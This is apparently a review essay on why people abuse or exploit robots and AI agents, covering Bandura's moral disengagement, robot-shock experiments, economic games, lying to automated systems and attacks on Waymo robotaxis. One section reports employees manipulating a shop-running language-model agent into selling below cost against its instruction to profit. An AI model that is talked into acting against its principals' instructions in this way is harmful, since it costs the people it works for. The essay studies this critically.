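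Restraint can also come from concern for people. Someone who is certain that robots feel nothing may still think it wrong to break other people's property or frighten passers-by. Bandura's mechanisms readily apply here because the victims are human. An attacker can minimise the harm to an owner by thinking "the company can afford it", whether the target is a robot, a rental scooter or a shop window. If the attacker's only scruple concerned property, mind attribution (the degree to which a person credits something with thoughts and feelings) would make little difference.

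Attackers who make excuses may have felt some restraint, since people seldom justify things they see nothing wrong with. The most common reasons the Osaka children gave, curiosity and enjoyment, explain the hitting but don't justify it. These answers are therefore weak evidence of moral disengagement, and many of the children may not have thought about right and wrong until an interviewer asked.

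Keijsers and colleagues point out that bullying means trying to hurt or humiliate someone, so a bully needs a target that can be hurt or humiliated. The Los Angeles man who told a delivery robot "You suck" was treating it as something that could be insulted. Giving a robot more of a mind might therefore both strengthen the case for protecting it and make it more satisfying to bully.

### Orders to shock and "kill" a robot

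In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants acted as supervisors who could punish poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks of varying strength. They heard the recipients described in humanising, animal-like or neutral terms. Supervisors gave stronger shocks to the dehumanised recipients, and punished them most severely when responsibility was also shared among a group. Those who were individually responsible for shocking humanised recipients rarely made excuses for punishment and uniformly condemned it.

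Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, adapted an experiment by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, who had ordered participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong shocks, which were fake. Bartneck and Hu used a robot as the learner. They asked 20 students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven to teach it word pairs and to raise the voltage by 15 volts after every mistake. The robot had an expressive face and moving arms, and it protested as the shocks increased. When participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

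All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40 per cent of participants had gone that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts. The result for a visible virtual character was in between. Bartneck and Hu report that in an experiment by Mel Slater's team, 17 of the 23 people who could see the character went to the top voltage, as did everyone who couldn't see it. This difference fits Bandura's point about visible suffering, although the participants knew that the character was not real.

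The Eindhoven result shows that people will hurt a robot more readily than a person when an experimenter tells them to, but it doesn't show why. Displacement of responsibility is one explanation, but the participants may simply have believed that the robot could not suffer. The study can't separate the two because it had no group that acted without orders. The experimenter also spoke for the robot's owner, so participants had no reason to worry about damaging someone else's property, whereas a passer-by on the street has no such permission. The comparison with humans is also weak because it relied on Milgram's decades-old American data instead of a second group in Eindhoven.

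Since everyone in the earlier experiment had reached the maximum, Bartneck and Hu tried a harsher test. They gave each of 25 design students, aged 19 to 25, a small crawling robot that followed the light of a torch. In the "smart" version both light sensors worked at full sensitivity, while in the "stupid" version one was turned down, so the robot had trouble reaching the light. After three minutes, a computer always announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its "genes".

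The students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one. If the robot's intelligence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045). That is weak evidence, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of students, since its breakdown by sex and robot type adds up to 22, not 25. Damage did not differ significantly between the two versions.

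More blows do not necessarily mean more cruelty. A student who felt sorry for the robot might have destroyed it with one hard blow, or tapped it several times to avoid smashing it, and the videos showed both behaviours. Students may also have held back with the smart robot because it looked more expensive. Bartneck and Hu had planned to measure how long people hesitated, which would have been a better sign of restraint, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the participants.

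At least some of the students had to overcome qualms about hitting the robot with a hammer, even though it was a cheap toy with no face. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and another called the robot innocent. Almost everyone in the usable videos giggled or laughed towards the end, which Bartneck and Hu compared with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, later cautioned that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse. The same caution applies to the shock experiment. Neither experiment is strong evidence about people who attack robots without being told to.

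### Attributed mind and abusive language

Verbal abuse is easier to study than physical attacks because it doesn't damage the robot. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured verbal abuse of virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they were. They also tried to make some participants feel powerful, because research on people had linked power with denying that others have minds. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they responded to it. The robot's human likeness did not by itself predict aggression.

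The link between attributing less mind to a robot and abusing it more fits Bandura's account of dehumanisation, but the results on power do not. Feeling powerful did not make participants attribute less mind to the robot. Those who felt powerful were significantly less abusive to the less humanlike robot, the reverse of what research on how people treat each other would suggest. The link between mind and abuse disappeared in one condition, when participants faced the less humanlike robot without a reminder of power. Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people dehumanise robots, but differently from how they dehumanise other people.

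It is also unclear whether people insult a robot because they think it has no mind, or insult it first and then, to feel better about it, decide that it has no mind. Bandura's theory allows for both. To find out, researchers would need to change how much mind people think a robot has and see whether they treat it differently, which Keijsers and colleagues attempted in 2021.

In their first experiment, 193 online participants read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or interfering with its power supply. Half read that the robot had a personality and emotions, and the other half that it only simulated them. The first group condemned the mistreatment slightly more, at 3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale, though both averages were below the midpoint.

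In the second experiment, 67 people on a university campus spent ten minutes with Vector, a toy-sized robot with animated eyes. The researchers had again told half of them that it could think and feel. The participants followed instructions that included calling Vector a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Afterwards they chose one of four reviews to display publicly beside it. Two were condescending (one called Vector "just a silly little robot"), and choosing either counted as humiliating it.

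The description of Vector's mind again increased condemnation of mistreatment, from 3.57 to 3.98 on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on which review the same participants chose, which was their only voluntary act toward the robot.

The experiment had only 67 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and a condescending review is a very mild form of abuse. Some people may have picked one out of affection, since one of the condescending reviews called Vector adorable as well as "not the brightest". Affection would explain the otherwise strange finding that people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were also more likely to choose a condescending review. Still, if attributing less mind to a robot straightforwardly caused abuse, changing people's beliefs about Vector's mind should have had some effect, and it apparently had none.

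Abuse of robots may partly reflect the character of the people who commit it. In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) studied 40 Twitter users who had written to Bina48 or Sophia, two robots with Twitter accounts. Half of the users had been abusive. The researchers then coded 50 other tweets by each user from around the same time, 2,000 in all, as abusive or not.

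On average, 15 per cent of the tweets by people who had abused a robot were abusive, compared with 3 per cent for the others. The difference is more than one standard deviation (d = 1.07), which is large for psychology. Some of these people seem to have treated the robot much as they treated other people, so they would not have needed to think of it as mindless before abusing it.

The researchers could not tell whether these people were habitually abusive or just having a bad week, because the tweets all came from around the time of the message to the robot. The standard deviation among the abusive users was as large as their average, so some of them were probably polite nearly everywhere else. Insulting a celebrity robot on Twitter is also very different from kicking a delivery robot, and nobody appears to have checked whether the same people do both.

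### Judging abuse from a video

Bartneck and Keijsers compared human and robot victims directly, using a spoof video by the special-effects company Corridor Digital in which people torment a humanoid robot until it fights back. The company had built the computer-generated robot over the movements of a human actor, so it also had footage of the same attacks on a man. The researchers cut each version into 14 clips of abuse and two of the victim retaliating, and showed each participant one version.

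The study recruited 166 people online and kept 127 after excluding those who had seen the film before or found it unrealistic. Viewers rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average rating was 2.40 for abusing the human and 2.53 for abusing the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.275).

Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that people considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. Their result doesn't establish this, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. When the excluded viewers were included, the gap grew a little and came closer to significance (p = 0.076). The actor also moved stiffly to imitate the robot, so viewers may have reacted to him less than they would to a real victim. But even if viewers do judge the robot's abuse a little more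 leniently, the gap is tiny compared with the one between the Eindhoven experiment, where every participant shocked the robot to the limit, and Milgram's, where fewer than half did that to a person.

In the clips of retaliation, viewers did find it more acceptable for the human to fight back (3.74) than for the robot (2.99). The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how abusive viewers thought the retaliation was, so the same blow seems to have looked more abusive coming from a machine. Many viewers apparently wanted people to leave the robot alone but did not think it had a right to defend itself.

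The two papers by Fan Yang's group compare robots with one another. Participants watched a roughly 35-second video of people abusing a six-legged "spider", a two-legged robot or a humanoid. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, average anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Viewers of the two-legged robot also reported more guilt than viewers of the spider. The paper's text says this was also true of the humanoid, but the difference in its table of comparisons falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

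In the second paper, Yang and colleagues sorted viewers by their moral values. Viewers they called high in progressivism put more weight on care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity. They mainly conclude that a robot's form determines whether people extend moral concern to it, and that people's values shape how they reason about it. The anger scores give statistical support for the claim about form, but the claim about values rests on the researchers' reading of written answers, since the statistics showed no significant interaction between values and type of robot.

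These two papers almost certainly describe the same sample. Both report 201 participants recruited through Prolific, 107 men and 93 women, with a mean age of 43.60 and a standard deviation of 11.86. The average anger score and the result of the statistical test of how humanlike the robots seemed also match to the second decimal, and several written answers appear in both papers. The 2026 paper cites the 2025 one as earlier support for its argument without mentioning that the participants are the same, so readers who treat them as two studies would count the same evidence twice.

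Another weakness in both papers is that the videos differed in more than the robot. In the spider video, a person broke off the legs one at a time, and several viewers took this for an engineering test of whether the robot could keep walking. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and shoved the robots. The bullying, rather than the robots' appearance, may have made viewers angrier. Bartneck and Keijsers avoided this problem by keeping the attacks identical.

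### Whether humanlike design protects a robot

Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks robotaxis are easy targets partly because they do not look like people. In Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025), he calls them "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox" and doubts that people would do the same to something that felt more like a person. This is an opinion, and people have also attacked robots with human features. Children punched the humanoid Robovie, and in 2015 someone in Philadelphia decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot with a face and limbs. Calo could still be right about the worst attacks, since people seem to set fire only to cars.

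In four experiments with food-delivery robots, completed in 2025 as part of doctoral research at Temple, Ouellette found that making the robots appear more humanlike did not reduce aggression. Ouellette told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, that people "were willing to harm the robot" about equally with and without human design features.

The experiments also compared two reasons for kicking a robot. The instrumental reason was to get $100, and the moral reason was that the robot seemed to deserve it because it was malfunctioning or in the way. Participants were more aggressive for the money, which surprised Ouellette, who had expected a malfunction to provoke more aggression. Telling people that robots were displacing workers made no difference.

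These results are evidence against attribution of blame and moral justification being major causes, at least in that setting. The effect of money is harder to interpret, because a researcher who offers $100 for kicking a robot also implies that the kick is allowed, so displacement of responsibility may have contributed. Nobody pays people to kick robots on the street, though views and likes on social media could be a similar reward. A robot that blocks someone's way on the street also inconveniences them, whereas a malfunction in an experiment has no consequences for the participant.

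Ouellette also found that dehumanisation "consistently emerged as a mechanism normalizing harm". *Billy Penn* goes too far in inferring from this that giving robots human features creates the conditions for dehumanising them. If people were about equally willing to harm robots with and without such features, the features did not make harm more likely either. A questionnaire meant to identify people generally inclined to dehumanise others gave inconsistent results, which fits poorly with the Twitter study's finding that people who abused robots were more abusive overall.

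The apparent disagreement between Yang's group and Ouellette about whether humanlike design helps becomes much smaller when the studies are sorted by what people had to do.

| Study | What participants did | Effect of more mind or more humanlike form |
|---|---|---|
| Yang's group, one sample | Watched abuse | More anger |
| Keijsers and colleagues | Judged mistreatment | More condemnation |
| Keijsers and colleagues | Chose a review to display | No detectable effect |
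| Keijsers and Bartneck | Answered a virtual robot | Less abuse with more attributed mind, but no effect of form by itself |
| Ouellette | Indicated willingness to harm a robot | No protection from humanlike features |

People who watch abuse give up nothing by feeling angry, while attackers have some reason to go ahead, such as money, fun or the approval of friends. In Bandura's theory, people disengage their moral restraint when they want to do something it forbids. A humanlike robot could therefore arouse real concern in nearly everyone who watches a video and still get kicked, because the person kicking it has a motive to set that concern aside. Of the individual experiments, the one with Vector's reviewers comes closest to showing this, because the researchers recorded both the reviewers' opinions and their choices.

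*Billy Penn* writes of subjects who "kicked" robots, but Ouellette measured how willing people said they were to be aggressive, which may differ from how they would behave. People may hide their aggression from a researcher, or they may agree to kick a robot for $100 and then hesitate in front of a real one. A more direct test would add eyes to a randomly chosen half of a company's delivery robots, send all of them along the same routes, and count the attacks per trip. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

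The two lines of research lead to opposite advice for designers. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* recommends prioritizing humanlike features where the risk of abuse is high. Donald Hantula, Ouellette's academic adviser, would rather "let them be rectangles on wheels". The evidence on attackers somewhat favors Hantula's position, because the studies closest to actual mistreatment found no benefit from humanlike form. The case for eyes and faces is stronger if they are meant to win over bystanders, who might tell an attacker to stop.

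Seeing a robot as capable of emotion may not make people more likely to defend it. Keijsers and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan and others in which an actor mistreated Cozmo, a small toy robot, during a game, and the researchers recorded whether participants objected. Participants rated Cozmo as more capable of human emotion when it celebrated its successes and mourned its losses than when it showed no emotion. They were also slightly less likely to defend the emotional version, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

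## How people exploit machines built to cooperate

People can take advantage of a machine without kicking or insulting it. A customer can exploit a software agent's helpfulness by talking it into selling at a loss, and a driver can exploit a robotaxi's caution by refusing to let it out of a side road. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested how people treat a cooperative machine when money is at stake. They use the term to mean a greater willingness to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person.

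The researchers ran nine experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants played economic games, in which two players' choices decide how many points each receives, and received money for their points. Each participant played once, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and knew which. The agent copied human behaviour, so it cooperated about as often as people did in the same game.

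### The Trust game

In the first experiment, 403 people played the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once or trust the second player, who then either shares the points or takes them all.

| First player | Second player | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Does not move | 30 | 30 |
| Trusts | Shares | 70 | 70 |
| Trusts | Takes everything | 0 | 100 |

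Each point was worth two cents, so taking everything earned the second player $2.00 instead of $1.40. The first player could not retaliate because the two never met again.

If second players share with probability p, trusting earns the first player 70p points on average, which is more than the certain 30 only when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Second players shared with a human 75 per cent of the time, so trusting earned a person 52.5 points on average. They shared with the AI agent only 34 per cent of the time, so trusting earned it about 24. A program designed to maximise its own points would therefore end the game at once when paired with a person, leaving both with 30 points when they could have had 70.

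Distrust of machines can't explain this gap, because second players knew that the agent had already trusted them. Participants in most of the games also predicted what their partner would do, and they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
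| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. People betrayed the AI more often than they betrayed humans in both games, but the evidence is weaker than in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both results would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, while the Trust result would still be clearly significant.

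The Stag Hunt tested for something closer to hostility. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who betrays a cooperative partner gets only 50, and the partner gets nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat a machine might accept the lower score, yet 80 per cent of participants cooperated with the AI, not significantly fewer than the 86 per cent who cooperated with a human. Most people seem to have exploited the machine for their own gain, without wanting it to lose.

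The first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, so the researchers also designed a game called Reciprocity, in which the partner's cooperation is plainly kind. The partner takes a risk that can't increase its own earnings, and the participant then either splits the proceeds equally or takes everything. Of the participants who reached this decision, 43 per cent split the proceeds with a human and 22 per cent with the AI.

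### Guilt and the comparison with Japan

Participants who betrayed a kind AI in the Reciprocity game reported significantly less guilt than those who betrayed a kind person. Karpus and colleagues summarise this by saying that people feel guilty when they exploit humans but not when they exploit AI agents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports averages that are less dramatic than this summary. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a partner in the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma rated their guilt at an average of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI.

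These averages probably understate the difference, because they leave out everyone who cooperated. In the Trust game, only a quarter of second players betrayed a human, and those who would have felt worst about it presumably shared instead. Two thirds betrayed the AI, including many who would probably have shared with a person.

Participants' weak guilt about exploiting machines fits Bandura's view that self-blame restrains people, but they reported it only after they had acted, so it may not have caused their choice. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may not mind earning more than a machine, or may think they owe it no sacrifice in return because it was programmed to cooperate.

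For the later paper, the researchers recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021, translated the original instructions and compared the results with the American data. Second players in Japan shared with the AI 56 per cent of the time and with a human 66 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates with humans and with the AI differed by only one percentage point. Japanese participants who exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 in the United States. They felt about as guilty when they exploited a human.

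The paper describes algorithm exploitation as "absent in Japan", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Among players who could exploit a partner, 61 per cent cooperated with the AI and 69 per cent with a human. If that gap was real, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. There is better evidence that exploitation in the Trust game was weaker in Japan than in the United States. The Prisoner's Dilemma results did not differ clearly between the two countries.

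Karpus and colleagues suggest that if the games reflect real behaviour, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. But the children who punched Robovie were also in Japan, so how fairly adults share money with a program may be a poor guide to how a group of six-year-olds will treat a robot in a mall.

### Lying to a machine

A customer can also exploit a machine by lying to it, for instance by telling a refund system that a parcel never arrived. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), 468 participants recruited through two universities in Zurich tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and reported the results. They received two Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning toss, and nobody could check whether any one person had lied.

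Honest reports would average 50 per cent wins, so the researchers could estimate cheating in each group. Suppose participants report a share p of their tosses as wins and never conceal a real win. Half the tosses are real wins, so the other p − ½ are misreported losses. Since half of all tosses are losses, the share of losses misreported is m = 2p − 1. A group that reports 60.1 per cent wins has misreported about 20.2 per cent of its losing tosses.

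| How participants reported | Wins reported | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 53.5% in 2013, 54.0% a year later | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 62.0% in 2013, 61.3% a year later | 23.4% |
| Call to an automated voice system | 60.1% | 20.2% |

Participants cheated about as much with the automated system as with the silent form, even though the system used recordings of the experimenters' own voices. Hearing a human voice was apparently not enough to keep people honest when no person was listening.

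The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, reports that 9 per cent of participants cheated with a person and 22 per cent with a bot. These numbers match the combined shares of misreported losing tosses, so they don't measure how many people lied. The "bot" group also includes everyone who filled in the online form.

In this experiment, unlike in the Trust game, the researchers paid for every false win, whether participants reported to a person or a machine, so a machine's inability to suffer can't explain the difference. Maréchal and colleagues think that people worry less about looking dishonest when no one is listening. Implausible reports support this. Eight or more wins should occur by luck about 5.5 per cent of the time, but 8.4 per cent of participants who reported to a person claimed that many, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine.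 Claims of six or seven wins, which arouse less suspicion, were about equally common in both groups.

In a second experiment, new participants completed one round of coin tosses, then chose whether to report another round through the form or in a call. About half chose the form. Each extra win participants had claimed in the first round made that choice about 4 percentage points more likely. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer customers a similar choice and focus their audits on those who avoid speaking to a person. This policy would also subject many honest customers to audits because they dislike telephone calls.

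### Machines that talk back

Experimental results since 2021 are mixed on how general algorithm exploitation is. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners had performed equally well. People were less generous towards the artificial agents and less concerned about treating them morally. But they trusted the agents about as much as they trusted humans, and their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls lower cooperation with machines a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

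Some of the disagreement may come from how the machine behaves. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 study, said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if people realise a robot will cooperate whatever they do, "we will use it to our selfish interest". The study didn't test this directly, since its agent cooperated only as often as people did.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) came closer in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some partners were agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One type of agent tried to help its partner and cooperated almost every time. A second pursued its own interests. A third, the "fair" type, balanced both players' interests while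 slightly favouring its own.

When participants knew what they were playing against, they cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated significantly less with the helpful agents, by about half a standard deviation, even though they rated those agents more trustworthy and likable than human partners.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as the fair agents did. But the three types of agent also differed in many other ways, including what they wrote, and nobody varied promise-breaking on its own, so the finding doesn't show that a shop's chatbot should break promises.

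*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found no sign that people cooperate less with a machine than with a human once they can talk to it. Its 234 participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those playing the chatbot cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without conversation and in 84 per cent after a single chat at the start of each game. With a chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more than participants playing a human did, but the gap had largely closed by the last few games.

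Players could also expect to earn fewer points by exploiting this partner than by cooperating with it. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round, mutual betrayal earned each 17, and betraying a cooperator earned the betrayer 37. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, steady cooperation would earn about 150 points. A player who betrayed from the start would get 37 points in the first round and about 17 in each of the other four, or about 105 in all, because the AI usually stopped cooperating after a betrayal. In Wang's experiment the partner changed every round, so people could exploit a helpful agent and never meet it again.

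Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, since cooperation was far lower without conversation, even though the incentives were the same. Anwar and Georgalos had no group of humans playing each other in silence, so we can't tell from their study whether people penalised the silent AI. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a Spanish laboratory study with the reverse of the result that retaliation alone would predict. People cooperated equally with humans and artificial agents in single games, but less with the agents in repeated ones. They exploited the agents more even when an agent was playing on behalf of a person.

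People may behave differently in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and a computer player in a group and asked everyone to contribute to a common fund. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The label made no detectable difference among the 236 participants, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 per cent of the money each player had available. But players saw only the group's total, and two of the other three members were human under either label. Anyone who held back money was therefore mostly exploiting people, which makes the study a weak test of whether they would exploit a machine.

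Experiments also differ in who, if anyone, benefits from a machine's earnings. *Algorithm exploitation* included one version in which the agent's earnings went to an institution, and participants still exploited it in the Trust game. In the Japanese study, nobody benefited from the agent's points. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* examines the instructions in more than 160 studies and reports that the studies differ drastically on this point and on what they tell participants about it. Leaving a machine with nothing is hardly selfish if its points are worthless. A commercial agent's losses always fall on somebody, though the customer may never think about who.

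### An office shop that gave too many discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that dealt with real customers. In 2025 Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude, Anthropic's language model, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, take notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by selling popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

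The Decoder reports that employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes, small blocks of a dense, expensive metal, for a fraction of their value. Claudius also gave discounts and sold other goods below cost, and the shop lost money.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude, gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that the business performed significantly better, and it eventually became profitable. Because Anthropic made several changes over the same period, the results don't show which helped most. People could still manipulate the agent, and Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a "capable" agent and a "completely robust" one.

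The customers do not appear hostile in any of these accounts. They worked for the company that had built the agent, and the experiment was meant to test how such agents cope with real business, so an employee who exposed a weakness was arguably helping. Others may have wanted a cheap cube or enjoyed seeing what Claudius would agree to, much as people step in front of a delivery robot out of curiosity.

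The shop is also a poor example of an attack on a machine that is working as designed. Anthropic told the agent to make a profit, but the agent accepted prices that guaranteed a loss. Customers often ask for discounts, and a shopkeeper is supposed to refuse those that would lose money. Inventing a reason for the discount is worse than simply asking, because the sale then depends on a lie.

### What the games explain about bargaining

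The laboratory games explain only part of what happened in the shop. In the Trust game, the human and the AI made the same opening move, so any difference in how often second players shared came from the second players. Claudius may have attracted more outrageous requests than a human shopkeeper would, but it also seems to have granted requests that most shopkeepers would refuse, so customers could get bargains without being greedier than usual.

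A company could separate the two causes by having a person and an agent answer customers through the same text channel, with the same prices and discount limits. It would tell some customers they were writing to a person and others they were writing to an AI. If customers who believed they were writing to an AI made more extreme demands or lied more, regardless of who was answering, the results of the games would have predicted their behaviour well. If demands were similar but the agent gave away more than the person did, the problem would be mainly the agent.

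The Zurich results are probably the better guide to customer service, where companies often have to take a customer's word for what went wrong. They suggest that replacing a clerk with a chatbot will lead to more false claims, even if the chatbot is no easier to fool, because customers no longer have to lie to a person. This prediction is based on coin-toss experiments from 2013 and 2014. The machines in those experiments were a web form and a set of recordings, which could not follow up on an answer, whereas a modern agent can request a photograph of a damaged parcel.

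Office colleagues are also unusual customers because they meet the same agent repeatedly and may hear about each other's bargains, so a discount for one can lead everyone to ask for it. A stranger who uses a company's chatbot once is more like the second player in the Trust game, since neither has a reputation to protect or a later round in which the agent could refuse to deal. If the experiments carry over, exploitation should be more common among agents that serve strangers once than among agents that remember their customers and can turn them down next time.

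## Grievance and protest as reasons to attack

In spring 2026, a woman in Sheffield tipped a delivery robot on its side to stop it working, whereas people who talk a shop's chatbot into a discount need it to keep working. Sheffield Tribune's *Robot wars are raging in Meersbrook* reports that Alex Maxwell, a local resident, came across her tipping the robot over, and that the woman called it an act of "non-destructive civil disobedience".

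Few attackers give a political reason so plainly. Researchers who study human-robot interaction have mostly called vandalism senseless or immoral, and have tried to reduce it by redesigning robots or educating users. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from the field's conference in Edinburgh, argues that some attacks are ideological or political. These attacks express a view or serve a strategy in a wider social conflict, so the attacker's psychology and the robot's design only partly explain them. The paper applies this idea to the Waymos burned in Los Angeles in 2025, a security robot in San Francisco in 2017 and the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015. It claims only that not every attack on a robot is "malicious" destruction.

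### Six motives for vandalism

One of the most influential sociological theories of vandalism is a classification that the criminologist Stanley Cohen published in 1973, which sorts acts by the offender's purpose. *Defacing the map* (2014), a study of vandalism in online maps, summarises Cohen's types but combines tactical and ideological vandalism. The distinction is useful for attacks on machines, because someone can block a street with a burning robotaxi without having any opinion about robotaxis.

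Acquisitive vandals break something to take what is inside it. Wilkins, in *Bot Bashing*, mentions a video of a delivery robot cracked open on a Los Angeles pavement, which would be an example if somebody was after the food. Tactical vandals cause damage to achieve something else, as protesters do when they burn a car to stop traffic. Ideological vandals want to make a statement, like whoever sprayed "off our streets" on Starship's robots in Sheffield. Vindictive vandals want revenge. The man who eggs Waymos in Denver may be one of them, since Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that his car is registered to a company that provides cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

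Playful vandalism arises from a game, often without anyone intending the damage. Wilkins also mentions two men in Leeds who threw a delivery robot into a bush, probably in play but almost certainly on purpose. Malicious vandalism is an outburst of rage. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) accuses a 45-year-old man of attacking four Waymos in six weeks. On the last occasion, with a passenger in the car, he allegedly yelled incoherently and stomped on the windscreen until it caved in.

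In 1987 a researcher named Sutton added a type for people who damage things to gain or keep their friends' respect, for example on a dare. The men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement could belong to this type, and so could many of the children in Yamada's study.

These labels all depend on motive. Opening the robot in Los Angeles was acquisitive if the person was hungry, and probably malicious if they left the food inside.

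### The Waymos burned in Los Angeles

On 8 June 2025, people in downtown Los Angeles were protesting against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (De Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) cites a Los Angeles Times account in which a group smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tyres, sprayed them with anti-ICE slogans and set them on fire. Waymo counted at least six damaged cars over several days (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Analysts valued each car at $150,000 to $200,000. The attackers did not hurt any passengers or Waymo employees.

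The LA protests were political, but their slogans attacked ICE, and Hawkins (2025), in *How burning Waymos became the image of the LA protests*, notes that the protesters weren't rallying against Waymo. The company said it did not believe anyone had intentionally targeted its cars, which "happened to be present", though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

Waymo had about 300 cars in Los Angeles, according to The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis*, so people burning cars at random would probably not have picked so many of them. But they may have picked Waymos for practical reasons. A robotaxi has no driver to argue or speed away, and Hawkins points out that it is programmed not to run over people who stand in front of it. De Guzman and Sutherland also cite a Wall Street Journal report that people vandalised the cars partly to obstruct traffic.

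The same crowds damaged Lime electric scooters, which don't drive themselves. Scooters and robotaxis both stand unattended on the street and belong to a company, which suggests that at least some of the damage happened because they were easy to attack and had no individual owner to feel sorry for. Crowds have also attacked robotaxis at celebrations. During Lunar New Year festivities in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, people surrounded a Waymo and set it alight, and The Independent describes them as laughing and cheering.

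The claim that people ordered Waymos in order to burn them would, if true, be evidence of deliberate targeting, since the cars would not just have happened to be there. The Daily Dot traces the claim to an account that relays police radio traffic, which posted that people "keep calling them and then lighting them on fire". Waymo has said that some of the cars had been dropping off passengers nearby, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*. The company's booking records would show which cars had arrived for passengers who never got in. Even if people did order Waymos to burn them, they may have chosen them only because the cars come when called.

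### Surveillance

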